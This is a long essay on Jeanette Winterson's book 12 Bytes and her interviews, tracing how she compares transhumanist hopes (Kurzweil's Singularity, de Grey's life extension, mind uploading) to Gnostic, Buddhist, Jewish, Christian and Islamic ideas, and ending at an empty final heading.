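# Jeanette Winterson on transhumanism, religion and AI as a secular story of salvation

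## Winterson, 12 Bytes and the hopes it examines

Jeanette Winterson (born 1959) is an English novelist whose essay collection *12 Bytes* (2021) compares the hopes some technologists hold for artificial intelligence with the promises of religion. Most of those hopes belong to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and death. Transhumanists look forward to very long lives, machines far more intelligent than any person, and the transfer of minds from brains to computers. Winterson knows religious promises first-hand, because she grew up in a church that promised its members life after death.

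Winterson made her name with *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), a partly autobiographical first novel about a girl whose adoptive parents intend her to be a missionary but who falls in love with a woman. She wrote about machines in her fiction long before she wrote essays about them. Cripps (2022), in the Independent interview *Jeanette Winterson*, lists *The PowerBook* (2000), about the possibilities of the internet, *The Stone Gods* (2007), whose narrator falls in love with a robot, and *Frankissstein* (2019), a reworking of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

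### A Pentecostal childhood

Constance and Jack Winterson adopted Jeanette as a baby and brought her up in the Elim Pentecostal Church in Accrington, a Lancashire mill town. Pentecostals are Protestants who seek direct experience of the Holy Spirit. Her church taught that the body is temporary, that believers are on their way through this world to another, and that Christ will return and end the present order. At the Sydney Writers' Festival, around 2025, Winterson expressed part of this teaching in words close to an old gospel song: "This world is not our home. We're just passing through." The transcript is in UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI*.

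The end of the world was an everyday subject in Winterson's childhood home. In her memoir *Why Be Happy When You Could Be Normal?* (2013, first published in 2011), her mother waits for the Apocalypse and prays every day to die. The family went to church every night except Thursdays, and Winterson took a gym bag to school embroidered with THE SUMMER IS ENDED AND WE ARE NOT YET SAVED.

Winterson doesn't blame all of this on the church. Salon's review of her memoir *Why Be Happy When You Could Be Normal?* (2012) distinguishes the congregation, which gave working-class people a sense of purpose and a more thoughtful life, from her mother, who fixated on doom and whose idea of heaven was a big house with no neighbours. Winterson left home at sixteen, after her mother found out about her relationship with a girl, but she did not turn against religion as such. In a 2011 interview with Thorpe, in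 *Lit from Within*, she said she objected to organised religion and dogma. If she had to bet, she would bet on "some forming intelligence of some kind" in the universe, and she did not much care whether there was a life after this one. She also credited the Pentecostals with her sense that life is "luminous". So when Winterson calls a technological hope religious, she does not necessarily mean it as an insult.

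### The book

*12 Bytes* came out in Britain on 29 July 2021 and in the United States, according to Kirkus Reviews' *12 Bytes*, on 12 October. It has twelve essays of around 5,000 words each. The title plays on the computing term for a group of eight bits, each a 0 or a 1. Winterson sorts the essays into four "zones": "The Past", "What's Your Superpower", "Sex and Other Stories" and "The Future". In *Freewheeling Futures*, a long review of the book, Allington calls the term "zones" awkward. Each essay stands alone, and Winterson admits to some repetition between them.

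Religion is only one of Winterson's subjects. Stubbings's October 2021 review, *The internet of things*, describes essays that range from the Jacquard loom and Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer to the transistor, internet-enabled fridges and the sale of personal data. In *Radical and Regressive*, the literary scholar Laura-Jane Devanny (2026) describes "My Bear Can Talk" as an essay on the attachments people form to things that aren't human, "Hot for a Bot" as one on sex dolls, and "Fuck the Binary" as one on the stories that fix people's ideas about gender. Much of the book is a feminist history of who built computers and who got the credit. The comparison with religion runs throughout, and Winterson draws on Gnosticism, Buddhism and the *Epic of Gilgamesh* as readily as on the Bible she grew up with.

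Winterson wrote *12 Bytes* well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as the political theorist John Keane points out, so her examples of AI in daily life are ones a reader in 2021 would have met. The New Statesman (2021) mentions targeted advertising, chatbots, facial recognition and "empathetic fridges".

Vintage published the paperback of Winterson's *12 Bytes* (2022) on 13 October 2022 and advertises it as having "a new chapter", without naming the chapter's subject. ChatGPT was released some weeks later, so the chapter can't be about that. Its most likely subject is the metaverse, the shared virtual world for which Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, three months after the first edition. Keane (2025), in *A Dozen More Bytes*, quotes Winterson wondering whether the metaverse might be "the next step on our evolutionary journey", and a passage like that would fit a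 chapter she added in 2022. This is a guess from the dates, though a fairly good one.

### How she came to the subject

In the introduction to *12 Bytes* (Penguin, 2023), Winterson says that in 2009 she read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. She read it twice, "once for the sense and once for the detail". She then read *New Scientist*, *Wired* and the technology pages of the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic* every week for years, along with the *Economist* and the *Financial Times* to follow the money.

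When the AI researcher Toby Walsh asked her on stage in Sydney what had first drawn her to AI, she gave a different answer, *Frankenstein*. The two accounts are broadly compatible. She had already published two novels about computers and robots by 2009, so Kurzweil can't have started her interest, but he gave her a forecast with dates that she could check against the news.

She was struck by what the forecast implied about time. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, she writes, while computer processors run at billions of cycles a second. (This comparison somewhat overstates the computer's advantage, because billions of neurons work at once.) She adds that people, unlike machines, have a fixed span and then die, "and we hate it." She hears in this an old biblical blessing that, in the critic Harold Bloom's translation, promises more life.

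She expects today's AI to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that a person can do. In the introduction she writes "artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence" as if the two were much the same. Most writers reserve "superintelligence" for an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The distinction matters because Kurzweil gives the two different dates. Winterson also suggests that these developments may lead to a "post-human" future, in which people have altered themselves so much, or share the world with minds so unlike theirs, that "human" no longer describes it.

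Winterson proposes calling AI "alternative intelligence" at the end of the introduction, explaining that "we need alternatives", chiefly to war and climate breakdown. She thinks human beings love to divide themselves from one another and from the rest of nature, usually by rank, and that this habit has put the planet in danger. She hopes that an intelligence with a different origin might not share it. She was still using the phrase in Sydney, where she pointed out that AI has no skin colour and no sex and can't be bribed with yachts. She also said that people who worry about aligning AI with human values should look at what those values have produced in Gaza and Ukraine.

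### Merging with machines

Kurzweil's central forecast is that people will merge with their computers. In a Q&A about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that non-biological intelligence would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within 25 years. It would then quickly surpass human intelligence, because information technology keeps accelerating and machines can share knowledge instantly. Microscopic robots would work inside the body and brain, lengthening life and raising intelligence, until people and machines were hard to tell apart.

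Kurzweil calls the result the Singularity, a coming period in which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. He told ACM Ubiquity, a computing magazine, that he took the word from physics and was thinking of the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that an outside observer can't easily see past. The book set the date at 2045, as Lex Fridman recalled when introducing the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of his podcast.

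Kurzweil's dates come from a graph, which he explained on American radio in June 2024, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). It plots how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In 1939 a dollar bought 0.000007; in his latest figure it bought 135 billion. That is about 54 doublings in a little over eighty years, or one roughly every year and a half. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the page multiplies the quantity by the same amount, the points fall close to a straight line, even though the machines changed from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil extends the line until it reaches the power of a human brain.

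He needs an estimate of the brain's computing speed for that, and his estimates have differed. On the radio he said that matching a person would take about a trillion calculations per second, which his line reaches in 2029. Yet he had told ACM Ubiquity that the whole human species manages 10<sup>26</sup>, or more than 10<sup>16</sup> per person, which is over ten thousand times as much. Perhaps he was speaking loosely on one of these occasions. If he wasn't, the higher estimate would put the date about twenty years later, at the graph's average rate of doubling.

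Kurzweil has not changed his dates. On Science Friday he repeated his 1999 prediction that a computer would be able to do anything a person can by 2029, though he said it would probably happen sooner. He recalled that about a thousand people had discussed the original forecast at a Stanford conference and had guessed, on average, that it would take a hundred years. He also kept to 2045 for the Singularity, which he now described as a wireless link between the brain and the cloud. Thoughts from outside would appear without any typing, he said, and the experience would feel much like thinking does now. According to the publisher's summary, his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, predicts superintelligence in the 2030s and a millionfold gain in human intelligence by 2045.

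Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* calls the book "fanciful" and quotes Ray Kurzweil's description of the mechanism. Brain–computer interfaces would extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. On this plan, people would keep their bodies and living brains, but most of their thinking would eventually happen in the cloud.

### Repairing the damage of age

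Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist who began his career in computing, wants to keep the body working. Living damages cells and tissues, and the damage builds up for decades before it makes anyone ill. De Grey treats this as a maintenance problem, like keeping an old car running indefinitely by replacing parts as they wear out. In Winterson's summary, rejuvenation biotechnology would slow the build-up of damage in organs and tissues, and repair or replace whatever no longer works. She reports his figure of 1,000 years for how long people might then live.

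The number recalls the lifespans in Genesis, and simple arithmetic gives one of the same size. Today the risk of dying climbs steeply with age. Suppose that repair held the risk from accidents and any remaining diseases at one in a thousand each year. The average life would then last 1,000 years, since a constant yearly risk of 1/*n* gives an average of *n* years. Some people would still die at thirty, because de Grey proposes to end ageing, not death. The arithmetic also holds only if medicine can find and mend every kind of damage that matters, which is the hard part.

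Kurzweil has a similar hope, based on what he calls longevity escape velocity. He said on Science Friday that a person uses up a year of remaining life each year, but medical progress currently gives back about four months, for a net loss of eight. He expects progress to give back a full year somewhere between 2029 and 2035, after which a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. He is counting on AI to search for drugs and test them on simulated biology, and on artificial organs to replace worn ones. When the presenter suggested he had once imagined people living forever, he objected that a twenty-year-old with decades of life expectancy can still die tomorrow in an accident.

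De Grey's 1,000 years don't require every treatment to exist at the start. Someone aged sixty needs only therapies that will keep them healthy until eighty, when, if all goes well, better ones will be ready. This is why believers in life extension care so much about the next few decades, since anyone who dies just before the first therapies arrive gets none of the extra years.

### Uploading

Winterson introduces uploading as the fallback if the repairs fail. Uploading would transfer or copy a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In the usual proposal, a machine would scan the brain in enough detail to record its roughly 86 billion neurons and the thousands of connections each one has. In most versions, the scan would destroy the brain, because the machine would have to cut it into very thin slices to see the connections.

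Engineers then turn the scan into a model. Besides a map of the wiring, they need to know how strongly each connection works, how each type of cell responds to a signal, and how the connections change as a person learns. Finally, a computer runs the model. If the model is good enough, the program should remember what the person remembered and make the decisions the person would have made. It could have a robot body or a simulated one, and its owners could keep backups. Nobody has done any of this with a human brain.

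The proposal depends on its supporters' claim that a mind is a pattern of activity, and that the pattern would be the same mind whether it ran in cells or on silicon. Someone who thinks a mind depends on having a particular living body in the world will expect the program to be an imitation at best.

Even if the supporters are right, a puzzle remains. Suppose a gentler scanner leaves the brain intact. The program starts running and says that it is you, but you are still sitting in the chair. One obvious test is to question the program and see whether it answers as you would. Kurzweil has pointed out that this test is too strict, because the man he was ten years earlier could not have passed for the man he had become. People change and are still themselves. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect match, but the person in the chair will still die in the ordinary way.

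## The religious stories she finds in transhumanism

Someone who believes in an immortal soul can say that the soul stays with the living person left in the chair, and that the program is only a very good likeness. Most transhumanists don't believe in souls, but Winterson thinks they have kept much of the rest of religion. Her comparisons vary in quality, and they don't all fit the same technology.

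### The Blessing

*More Life Into a Time Without Boundaries*, an extract from the introduction to Winterson's *12 Bytes*, takes its title from Yahweh's promise to Israel, as the American critic Harold Bloom renders it in *The Book of J* (1990). J is the scholars' name for what many of them consider the oldest of four sources behind the first five books of the Bible, and Yahweh is the name this source uses for God. Winterson compares the promise to that of computing, asking, "Isn't that what computing technology will offer?" She passes over the more familiar "Be fruitful and multiply" because it is "a command, not a blessing".

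That is a mistake about Genesis. In Genesis 1:28, God's blessing of the first man and woman begins with "be fruitful and multiply." Bloom himself counted those words as a blessing. Humanities Underground's *All Flesh is Grass*, an essay on one of his later books, explains that he attributed "be fruitful" to the Priestly writer, a later source, and "more life" to J.

Bloom also argued that J was a woman of the royal court in Jerusalem in the tenth century BC. Winterson finds his arguments persuasive and is delighted by the idea that a woman invented God as a character. Biblical scholars were much harder on the book. Richard Elliott Friedman, who had himself suggested in 1987 that J might have been a woman, complained in *Scholar, Heal Thyself* that Bloom had the wrong text and that his collaborator, the poet David Rosenberg, had not really translated it. Jacob's wrestling match with God, for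 instance, belongs to a different source by the usual tests. In the Hebrew of Genesis 3:16, God tells Eve that her husband will rule over her, which is awkward for Bloom's theory, but Rosenberg's version omits any mention of ruling.

The other specialists were just as critical. Trible, in *The Bible in Bloom*, judged Bloom's portrait of J "ridiculous" by scholarly standards and accused him of removing the religion from a religious author. Waltke (1991), in *Harold Bloom And “J”*, called J a projection of Bloom's own psyche. A reviewer in First Things' *“J” in Bloom* pointed out that by 1990 many scholars doubted that J had ever existed as a separate, continuous work. Religion Online's *Wellhausen Goes to Yale* similarly argues that Bloom was taking readers back a century. Bloom's best defence was literary. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought any sensitive reader could tell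 that one of these writers was a genius and the others were pale beside her. He may well have been right about the prose, but its quality doesn't establish who wrote it.

Winterson's comparison could still hold, since it depends only on the blessing and not on its author. But the life without boundaries in the blessing belongs to Abram's family, which goes on after him. In Genesis 12 Yahweh tells Abram to leave home for a land he will be shown, and promises to make him a great nation and give him a great name. Later promises add descendants as numerous as the stars. Abram, by then called Abraham, dies at 175, rich in livestock, silver and gold but owning little land beyond a burial plot. Trible finds the same kind of blessing in the book of Ruth, where "more life" comes as food, a marriage and a baby. Even Bloom's own account, in Humanities Underground's summary, is about a name that will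 not be scattered, which a person can have without living for ever.

Two passages in J's stories go against the technological reading. At the end of the Eden story, Yahweh drives the man and woman out of the garden so that they can't eat from the tree of life "and live for ever". A few chapters later he limits human life to 120 years, on the usual interpretation of Genesis 6:3. The enormous lifespans in Genesis, such as Methuselah's 969 years, come mostly from the Priestly writer, whose blessing Winterson sets aside. So in the source she prefers, God refuses people the longer lives Aubrey de Grey wants to give them. The reviewer for *First Things* thought Bloom had missed this side of Eden too, and suggested a comparison with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero looks for immortality and goes home without it.

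Bloom doesn't seem to have meant endless life by his phrase "More Life." The Paris Review quotes an epilogue he wrote near the end of his life, after several serious operations, in which he concluded that "immortality is this life and so is redemption." Winterson calls More Life the blessing any of us would want. That is hard to dispute as a remark about what people want, but it is wrong about who was to receive the extra life the Bible promised.

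### A god with priests

Winterson also compares AI to God. Thomas-Corr (2021), in *Jeanette Winterson’s vision of the future of AI is messianic*, quotes her claim that "we are creating a God-figure", cleverer than people, non-material and free of human frailties, "who we hope will have the answers". Winterson sees a religion taking shape around this figure, "with its own followers, its creed, its orthodoxy, its heretics, its priests".

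Winterson then identifies who fills most of these roles, in a passage from her essay "Gnostic Know-How" quoted in the blog post *12 Bytes / Essays on Big Tech & AI* (2022). The believers are the "Singularity disciples", life-extension enthusiasts, start-ups working on mind uploading, people who put devices in their bodies, and laboratories that print body parts. The sceptics hold that humans are special and that talk of uploading distracts from climate breakdown, inequality and surveillance. The priests are the technologists, mostly men, who think they are chosen and who understand "the hard maths mysteries of programming the next world."

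Winterson casts the sceptics as the orthodox, because they defend the old belief in human specialness, while the transhumanists share what she calls a "Gnostic unorthodoxy". This makes sense if the established religion is humanism. It fits less well with her placing the priests among the transhumanists, since priests in most religions guard the orthodox teaching. She also describes the transhumanist creed as a central text about accelerating change that keeps "updating", whereas few churches would recognise a creed that its members keep revising.

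Winterson's most vivid example is a quantum computer, a machine that calculates using the behaviour of matter at very small scales. Poole (2021), in *The AI future looks positively rosy*, quotes her on IBM's Q System One, which sits in a nine-foot cube of black glass behind 700-pound doors. She compares it to a god in a temple that only high priests in special clothes may enter, and to a Pharaoh's dream. The priests are the best part of the comparison, because most people do have to trust a small group who understand the machines.

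But a god who needs a glass box and heavy doors is hardly non-material. Poole notes that Winterson herself insists elsewhere in the book that data, however weightless it seems, depends on a vast physical apparatus of transistors and satellites. An AI can move from one machine to another, which may be what she means by non-material, but it always needs some machine, unlike the God of the Bible, who made the material world and doesn't depend on it.

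The biblical writers called a god that people make an idol. In Isaiah 44, a carpenter cuts down a tree, burns half of it to cook his dinner, carves the other half into a god and asks it to save him. Winterson's warning is similar. Elizabeth Koning's 2022 review in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* quotes her fear that people could create a god "in our own image" that would be "warlike, needy, controlling". Koning, then a graduate student in computer science, found Winterson far more critical of what Koning calls the Church of Big Tech than of any traditional religion. An idol is a better match than God for what Winterson describes, except that Isaiah's mockery depends on the wooden god being powerless, while people who expect superintelligence expect it to do a great deal.

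### Damnation and rapture

In much public talk about AI, it will either bring the end times or save people from their sins. Allington quotes Winterson's list of what else people will escape: "labour / misery / death / monogamy (see Matthew 22:30) / childbearing / doubt". Winterson then invites readers to add their own wishes.

The Bible reference is a joke that depends on knowing the verse. The Sadducees, a Jewish group who denied that the dead would rise, try to catch Jesus out with a story about a woman who marries seven brothers in turn, as each dies and leaves her childless. They ask whose wife she will be when they all rise. Jesus answers that in the resurrection people "neither marry, nor are given in marriage", but are like the angels. He means that the question rests on a misunderstanding. Winterson reads his answer as a perk, since no marriage in heaven would mean no monogamy either.

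Three of the other items also have a biblical source, though she doesn't say so in the passage Allington quotes. Labour, painful childbearing and death are the penalties God announces to Adam and Eve before they leave Eden. A technology that removed all three would undo the Fall, so the comparison has more substance than its jokey tone suggests.

"Rapture" is a more specific idea, the belief of many evangelical Christians that in the last days Jesus will return and take the faithful up to heaven. They rely chiefly on Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which living believers are "caught up" in the clouds. The comparison with AI predates Winterson, who notes in "Gnostic Know-How" that people already call AI's coming glory "the Rapture of the Geeks". Like the Rapture, Ray Kurzweil's Singularity is supposed to come soon, on a predicted date, and change everything at once, and the people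 who expect it hope to be alive when it comes.

Paul was writing to people with that hope. Some Thessalonian Christians had died waiting for Jesus to return, and the survivors worried that the dead would miss it. He tells them that the dead will rise first and the living will then join them. Life extension offers no such comfort to anyone who dies too early. The nearest equivalent is cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, which Winterson discusses in her essay "Coal-Fired Vampire". It could help only people whose bodies were frozen soon enough after death, and nobody has yet revived any of them.

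The damnation half fits less well. The Christian story ends with a judgment, in which people are saved or damned for what they believed or did. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would kill the people who had warned against it along with the people who built it. That might be somebody's fault, but it would not be a judgment on the dead. Both stories do share a sense of living just before the end, with little time left to prepare, which Winterson's mother would have recognised.

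Keane thinks Winterson tells the rapture story herself. He reads her post-human future as a worldly version of baptism with the Holy Spirit, "a moment of Rapture" in which the saved leave for eternal life. He conflates two Pentecostal beliefs, since believers are baptized with the Spirit during their ordinary lives and carry on with them afterwards. This milder experience may be the better parallel for Winterson, who wants people to change and stay to look after the planet.

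### Gnosticism

Poole thinks Winterson objects to transhumanism because it is the wrong religion, rather than because it is a religion at all. Winterson treats Gnosticism and Buddhism more carefully than the other religious stories, and she finds things she likes in both.

The Gnostics belonged to various religious movements in the first centuries AD. In Humanities Underground's account of their beliefs, a lesser god, the demiurge, made this world, and the true God is a stranger to it. Creation and the Fall were the same event, because making the material world was the disaster. Each person carries a spark that belongs to the true God and is not part of creation. People escape by coming to know this (*gnosis* is Greek for "knowledge").

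Poole and Thomas-Corr both quote Winterson's sentence on the Gnostic view of the body: "Gnostics agree that being made of meat is ridiculous." (Thomas-Corr has "agreed".) The technological counterpart is mind uploading. Gnostics and believers in uploading both think the true self can leave the body and be better off without it, and both give a special place to the few who know how this is done.

The Gnostic comparison is probably her closest, but it covers uploading and very little else. Gnostics saw the body as a prison, so they would not want the extra 900 years in it that de Grey proposes. Kurzweil's plan also keeps the living body, at least to begin with, and adds to its brain. Even uploading would disappoint a strict Gnostic, because an uploaded mind would run on silicon and electricity, which are as much the demiurge's work as flesh is, and it would need someone to pay for the power.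 Knowledge also plays a different role. Gnostics sought insight into where they came from, and having that insight was the escape, or the start of it, whereas an engineer could upload someone who understood nothing.

Gnosticism is also hard to reconcile with the Blessing. J's Yahweh makes the world, walks about in it and gives people more life there, while the Gnostics thought the maker of this world was the problem. Bloom loved both and called himself a Jew with "strong Gnostic tendencies". Transhumanists may be similarly divided between those who want much more bodily life and those who want to be rid of it, and calling the whole movement Gnostic hides this disagreement.

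### Buddhism

The Buddhist comparison, made in the essay "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Buddha", is chiefly about the AI itself. Fantasy Literature's review of *12 Bytes* describes the essay as a tour from Greek philosophy through Newton and Einstein. In it, Winterson contrasts a mechanical universe made of separate things with a view she finds in both quantum physics and Buddhism, in which connections come first. She expects artificial general intelligence to share the second view. In a passage Thomas-Corr quotes, she writes that it will look for "relatedness, for connection, for what can be called the dance" rather than "thingness". She also expects it to have no use for possessions, because it will have no body, and hopes it will help people to end suffering.

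She has a good example of impermanence. In a passage Poole quotes, she writes that a program goes through reincarnation whenever it updates: "what it was it is no longer, but there is a continuity there." Buddhist teachers have used a similar picture for about two thousand years. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, a monk asks the king whether a lamp that burns all night has the same flame at dawn as at dusk. The flame is neither quite the same nor a different one, and the monk says that a person passes from one life to the next in the same way.

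Allington is open to the argument but unconvinced by it. He quotes Winterson's statement that "the material and the embodied are illusions", or at best temporary, and doubts that Buddhist enlightenment will align with an AI that thinks and makes decisions for itself. He doesn't explain why, but one good reason is that an AI that makes its own decisions must prefer some outcomes to others, and it could cling to those preferences as hard as a person clings to a house. Buddhists trace clinging to more than the body, since people also cling to opinions, pleasant states of mind and the wish to go on existing.

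In traditional Buddhist cosmology, the beings in the highest heavens have no bodies and spend thousands of aeons in states of pure mind. But they are not enlightened, and when they die they are reborn somewhere lower. So being free of a body, even for that long, doesn't by itself free anyone from suffering, though Winterson's argument depends on the idea that it does.

Buddhism poses a further difficulty for transhumanists because it denies that anyone has a lasting self. In one of his earliest discourses the Buddha goes through the parts of a person (body, feelings, perceptions, habits of mind and consciousness) and finds that each one changes and that none of them is the self. This makes the puzzle about the person in the chair less troubling. If there was never a fixed self to move, then perhaps we need only describe which memories and habits continue where, without asking whether the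 real person was moved. But it also removes the main reason for uploading. People want uploading to save themselves, and a Buddhist would tell them that the self they want to save doesn't exist and that wanting to save it is one of the things making them unhappy. Buddhists hope for rebirth to stop, whereas uploading is meant to keep someone going indefinitely.

### Leaving the body behind

According to UNSW's transcript of Winterson's Sydney event, the host credited her with seeing AI as a continuation of an age-old spiritual search for understanding and meaning. That idea is hard to object to when put so broadly, but she makes a more definite claim in "Gnostic Know-How". "You know the basics", she tells her readers, and lists the similarities between AI enthusiasts and old-time religion: this world is not my home, my self or soul "is separate from the Body", and there is another life after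 death. If those are the basics of religion, then religion has always promised to free the mind from the body.

This is true of much popular Christian belief, but not of the official doctrine. The main text is the fifteenth chapter of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. Some Christians in Corinth were saying that the dead do not rise. Paul replies that if so, Christ did not rise either, and their faith is worthless. He then explains what sort of body the dead will have by comparing the body in the grave to a seed. The plant looks nothing like the seed, but it grew from it. Paul writes of the body, "it is sown a natural body; it is raised a spiritual body."

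Paul's resurrected people still have bodies, though Winterson could fairly point to the word "spiritual" and to a later verse in which he says that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God". Readers have long argued about what a spiritual body might consist of. Paul writes of mortal people putting on immortality like clothing, whereas a Gnostic would have them shed the body. The Apostles' Creed, which many churches still recite, includes "the resurrection of the body". Koning describes Winterson as comparing faith in technology with the Christian hope of the resurrection, but the two hopes differ over the body.

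Rabbinic Judaism made belief in the resurrection of the dead a condition of belonging. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around AD 200, says that anyone who denies the resurrection has no share in the world to come. In the twelfth century the philosopher Maimonides made resurrection the last of his thirteen principles of Jewish faith. But he also thought that the risen dead would eventually die again, and that the final reward was a life of the mind without a body. His critics objected, but his view supports Winterson's case much better than Paul's does.

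Islam is equally definite that the body will be resurrected. In the seventy-fifth chapter of the Qur'an, God asks whether people think he can't reassemble their bones, and answers that he can restore even their fingertips. Some Muslim philosophers also preferred a purely spiritual afterlife. Around 1095, the theologian al-Ghazali listed this view among three philosophical teachings that put a person outside Islam.

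So the promise Winterson has in mind does exist inside these religions, mostly among philosophers and in ordinary believers' picture of a soul going up to heaven. Christian, Jewish and Muslim authorities defended a different doctrine against them, that God would give the dead their bodies back. That doctrine is closer to an upload that later receives a new body than to a mind that stays on a server. Winterson leaves room for such a body when she describes uploading, in Penguin's extract from the introduction, as a transfer to another platform, "initially not made of meat".

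## What she hopes for and what she ridicules

After describing uploading, Winterson asks the reader, "Would you choose that?" Her own answer has varied. She has written a comic novel about a scientist who wants to free the mind from the body, and she has joked about most of the people who promote the idea. But she has also said more than once that she would like it to happen. Her statements about leaving the body became warmer between 2019 and 2021 and have stayed fairly warm since, while her contempt for the men in charge of the technology has hardly changed.

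### Victor Stein and the sex robots

*Frankissstein* (2019) has two plots. In one, Mary Shelley writes *Frankenstein* by Lake Geneva. In the other, set around the time of Brexit, a transgender doctor, Ry Shelley, falls in love with Victor Stein, a celebrated professor of AI. In Australian Book Review's summary, they meet at Alcor, a real company in Arizona that freezes the dead. Victor tells Ry that he wants to end death by bringing preserved brains back to consciousness without their bodies. Ry supplies him with body parts, and Victor eventually shows Ry a secret underground laboratory where robots experiment on brains. Ry loves him despite considering him a "high-functioning madman".

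The sex robots provide most of the comedy, and Devers (2019), in *Weird science*, found them "truly hilarious". Winterson meant them to be funny, but she also finds them worrying. She thinks a sex doll copies a person but removes all the difficulty of getting on with one, and that selling such dolls turns relationships into products. Even so, she lets the salesman, Ron Lord, argue that he provides a social service, and she says she is fond of him.

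The novel is weaker evidence than it looks that Winterson rejects leaving the body. Victor is a madman, but she may have given him some of her own opinions to find out how they sound. He promises Ry that people who get out of their bodies will be able to take any form they like: "Animal, vegetable, mineral." Winterson later said much the same in her own voice. In Penguin's podcast *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson*, from around the end of 2023, she imagines uploaded people floating about in the cloud until they get bored, then coming back as an eagle, a greyhound or a seal. Victor also says that humans are now designing part of their own evolution, and she has come close to saying that too.

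Ry uses technology more modestly. When Victor asks why Ry is so at ease in their body, Ry answers, "Because it really is my body. I had it made for me." Ry has used medicine to get a body that suits them and intends to keep living in it.

### "Who is in charge of my downloads?"

*Jeanette Winterson and Mark O'Connell on the Future of Humanity* is a conversation about the novel, held over Google Docs shortly before the American edition came out. O'Connell is an Irish writer who spent time among transhumanists for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017). Part of the conversation took place on 24 September 2019, since Winterson mentions that the UK Supreme Court had ruled that day against Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament.

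O'Connell had heard Winterson speak at a conference in Leiden and thought she seemed much closer to being a transhumanist than he had expected. She did share the transhumanists' wish for a longer life. If an injection could keep her alive and well for another fifty years, she wrote, she would take it that day, retrain in medical science and "make another life". O'Connell wasn't sure he would want fifty extra years, though he thought he might accept ten at 85.

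She was much less certain about uploading, which she called "the secular version of eternity". She was "not sure" she would want it: "Eternity has always seemed like a long time to me." She also asked who would be in charge of her downloads, and saw "all sorts of horror scenarios there". The question is a practical one, because an uploaded person could exist only on a computer, and whoever owned the computer could copy, edit or switch off that person. Winterson joked about the same worry on stage in Sydney in 2025, when she told Toby Walsh that she could lock him in her laptop and never let him out. She then suggested that Mark Zuckerberg could stay in there like a genie who spends 3,000 years in a jar.

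She shows no such hesitation about cryonics, which she called an "interim non-solution" in 2019 and "the cassette tape of death technology" on the Penguin podcast. She argues that people who can upload their minds will have no use for a "miserable body" in a vacuum flask in Arizona. Her joke is that cryonics is out of date, which depends on uploading being possible. She leaves out that some believers in uploading want cryonics because anyone who dies before uploading is possible will need a preserved brain to scan.

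O'Connell had found that almost all transhumanists were men and asked Winterson why. She replied that men don't seem "too comfortable with Mother Earth". She said rich, clever men would sooner go to Mars than repair the planet they have, and that men who leave their partners for younger women and start second families are trying to cheat death. She was kinder about Ray Kurzweil. Her view was roughly that he is smart, rich and enjoys life, so he has no reason to want to die. She wanted the injection for more or less the same reason.

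By the end of the exchange she was much more hostile. She described a "death-wish" in world politics and said part of the madness was pretending people could be superhuman or fly off in a rocket. She said, "We do not need a savior—but we do need solutions." She feared that the people able to afford longer lives would be the ones "better off dead—for all our sakes". Her last question was how we might imagine our lives as "something really human—and not post-human and not trans-human".

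This is the strongest support for the hostile reading in anything she has said. But she says it at the end of a complaint about Airbnb, corporate jargon and the need to turn everyone into a buyer or a seller, which she calls a rant and apologises for, so she may have been objecting mainly to the selling. In 2023, however, she asked for the post-human future that she had set aside here.

### "I would love that"

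In a line that Thomas-Corr quotes, Winterson is "fascinated and horrified in equal measure" by how much AI enthusiasts resemble old-time religion. She had left one group of people who expected eternal life and was now hearing about it from engineers. Her alarm is natural, but we can't tell from it whether she thinks the engineers are wrong, so the line isn't enough to show that *12 Bytes* is a satire on transhumanists.

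She was blunter with Cripps, who interviewed her in July 2021, just before the book came out. She said she would "totally" accept an offer to upload her brain that day, leave behind her body "made of meat" and download herself into any other form whenever she liked: "I would love that." Less than two years earlier, she had been "not sure". She also said that she wasn't even sure she felt human, and that having more than one shape appealed to her: "It would be an awfully big adventure."

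The phrase comes from *Peter Pan*. Peter says it about dying, as the water rises around his rock in the lagoon. Winterson may or may not have meant the allusion, but it fits, because if the upload is only a copy, the person who agrees to it will die.

Winterson rarely asks to give up having a body permanently. In 2019 she guessed that a body might one day be "like a costume, put it on, take it off". In Sydney she imagined bodiless people downloading themselves for a holiday to eat burgers, drink beer and have sex on the beach. The Gnostics, whom she elsewhere compares to transhumanists, would have objected to this return to the body. She mostly wants to stop being confined to one body, which also explains why she can admire Ry and envy an uploaded eagle.

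She did not expect the route there to be safe, either. She told Cripps that brain implants might connect people directly to the devices around them within a decade, and that this would feel like magic. But she said people would accept each small step and might notice too late that they were in "a Big Brother situation".

Peirson-Hagger (2021), in *I'm an analogue human in a digital world*, reports that Winterson was to publish four ghost stories and an essay on her own supernatural experiences that November as Substack's writer in residence. Substack's announcement of the newsletter, "Mind Over Matter", describes stories and some encounters that she can't explain and isn't sure she believes in, rather than an argument for uploading minds. But a ghost is a mind that has lost its body, and when the stories appeared as a book, *Night Side of the River* (2023), some of them were about technology.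 On the Penguin podcast she discusses one in which a widow has her dead husband as an avatar, a digital figure in a virtual world. He is as lousy a husband as he was when alive, and runs off with another avatar to build a golf course. The widow falls in love with a computer program that treats her better.

### Better people first

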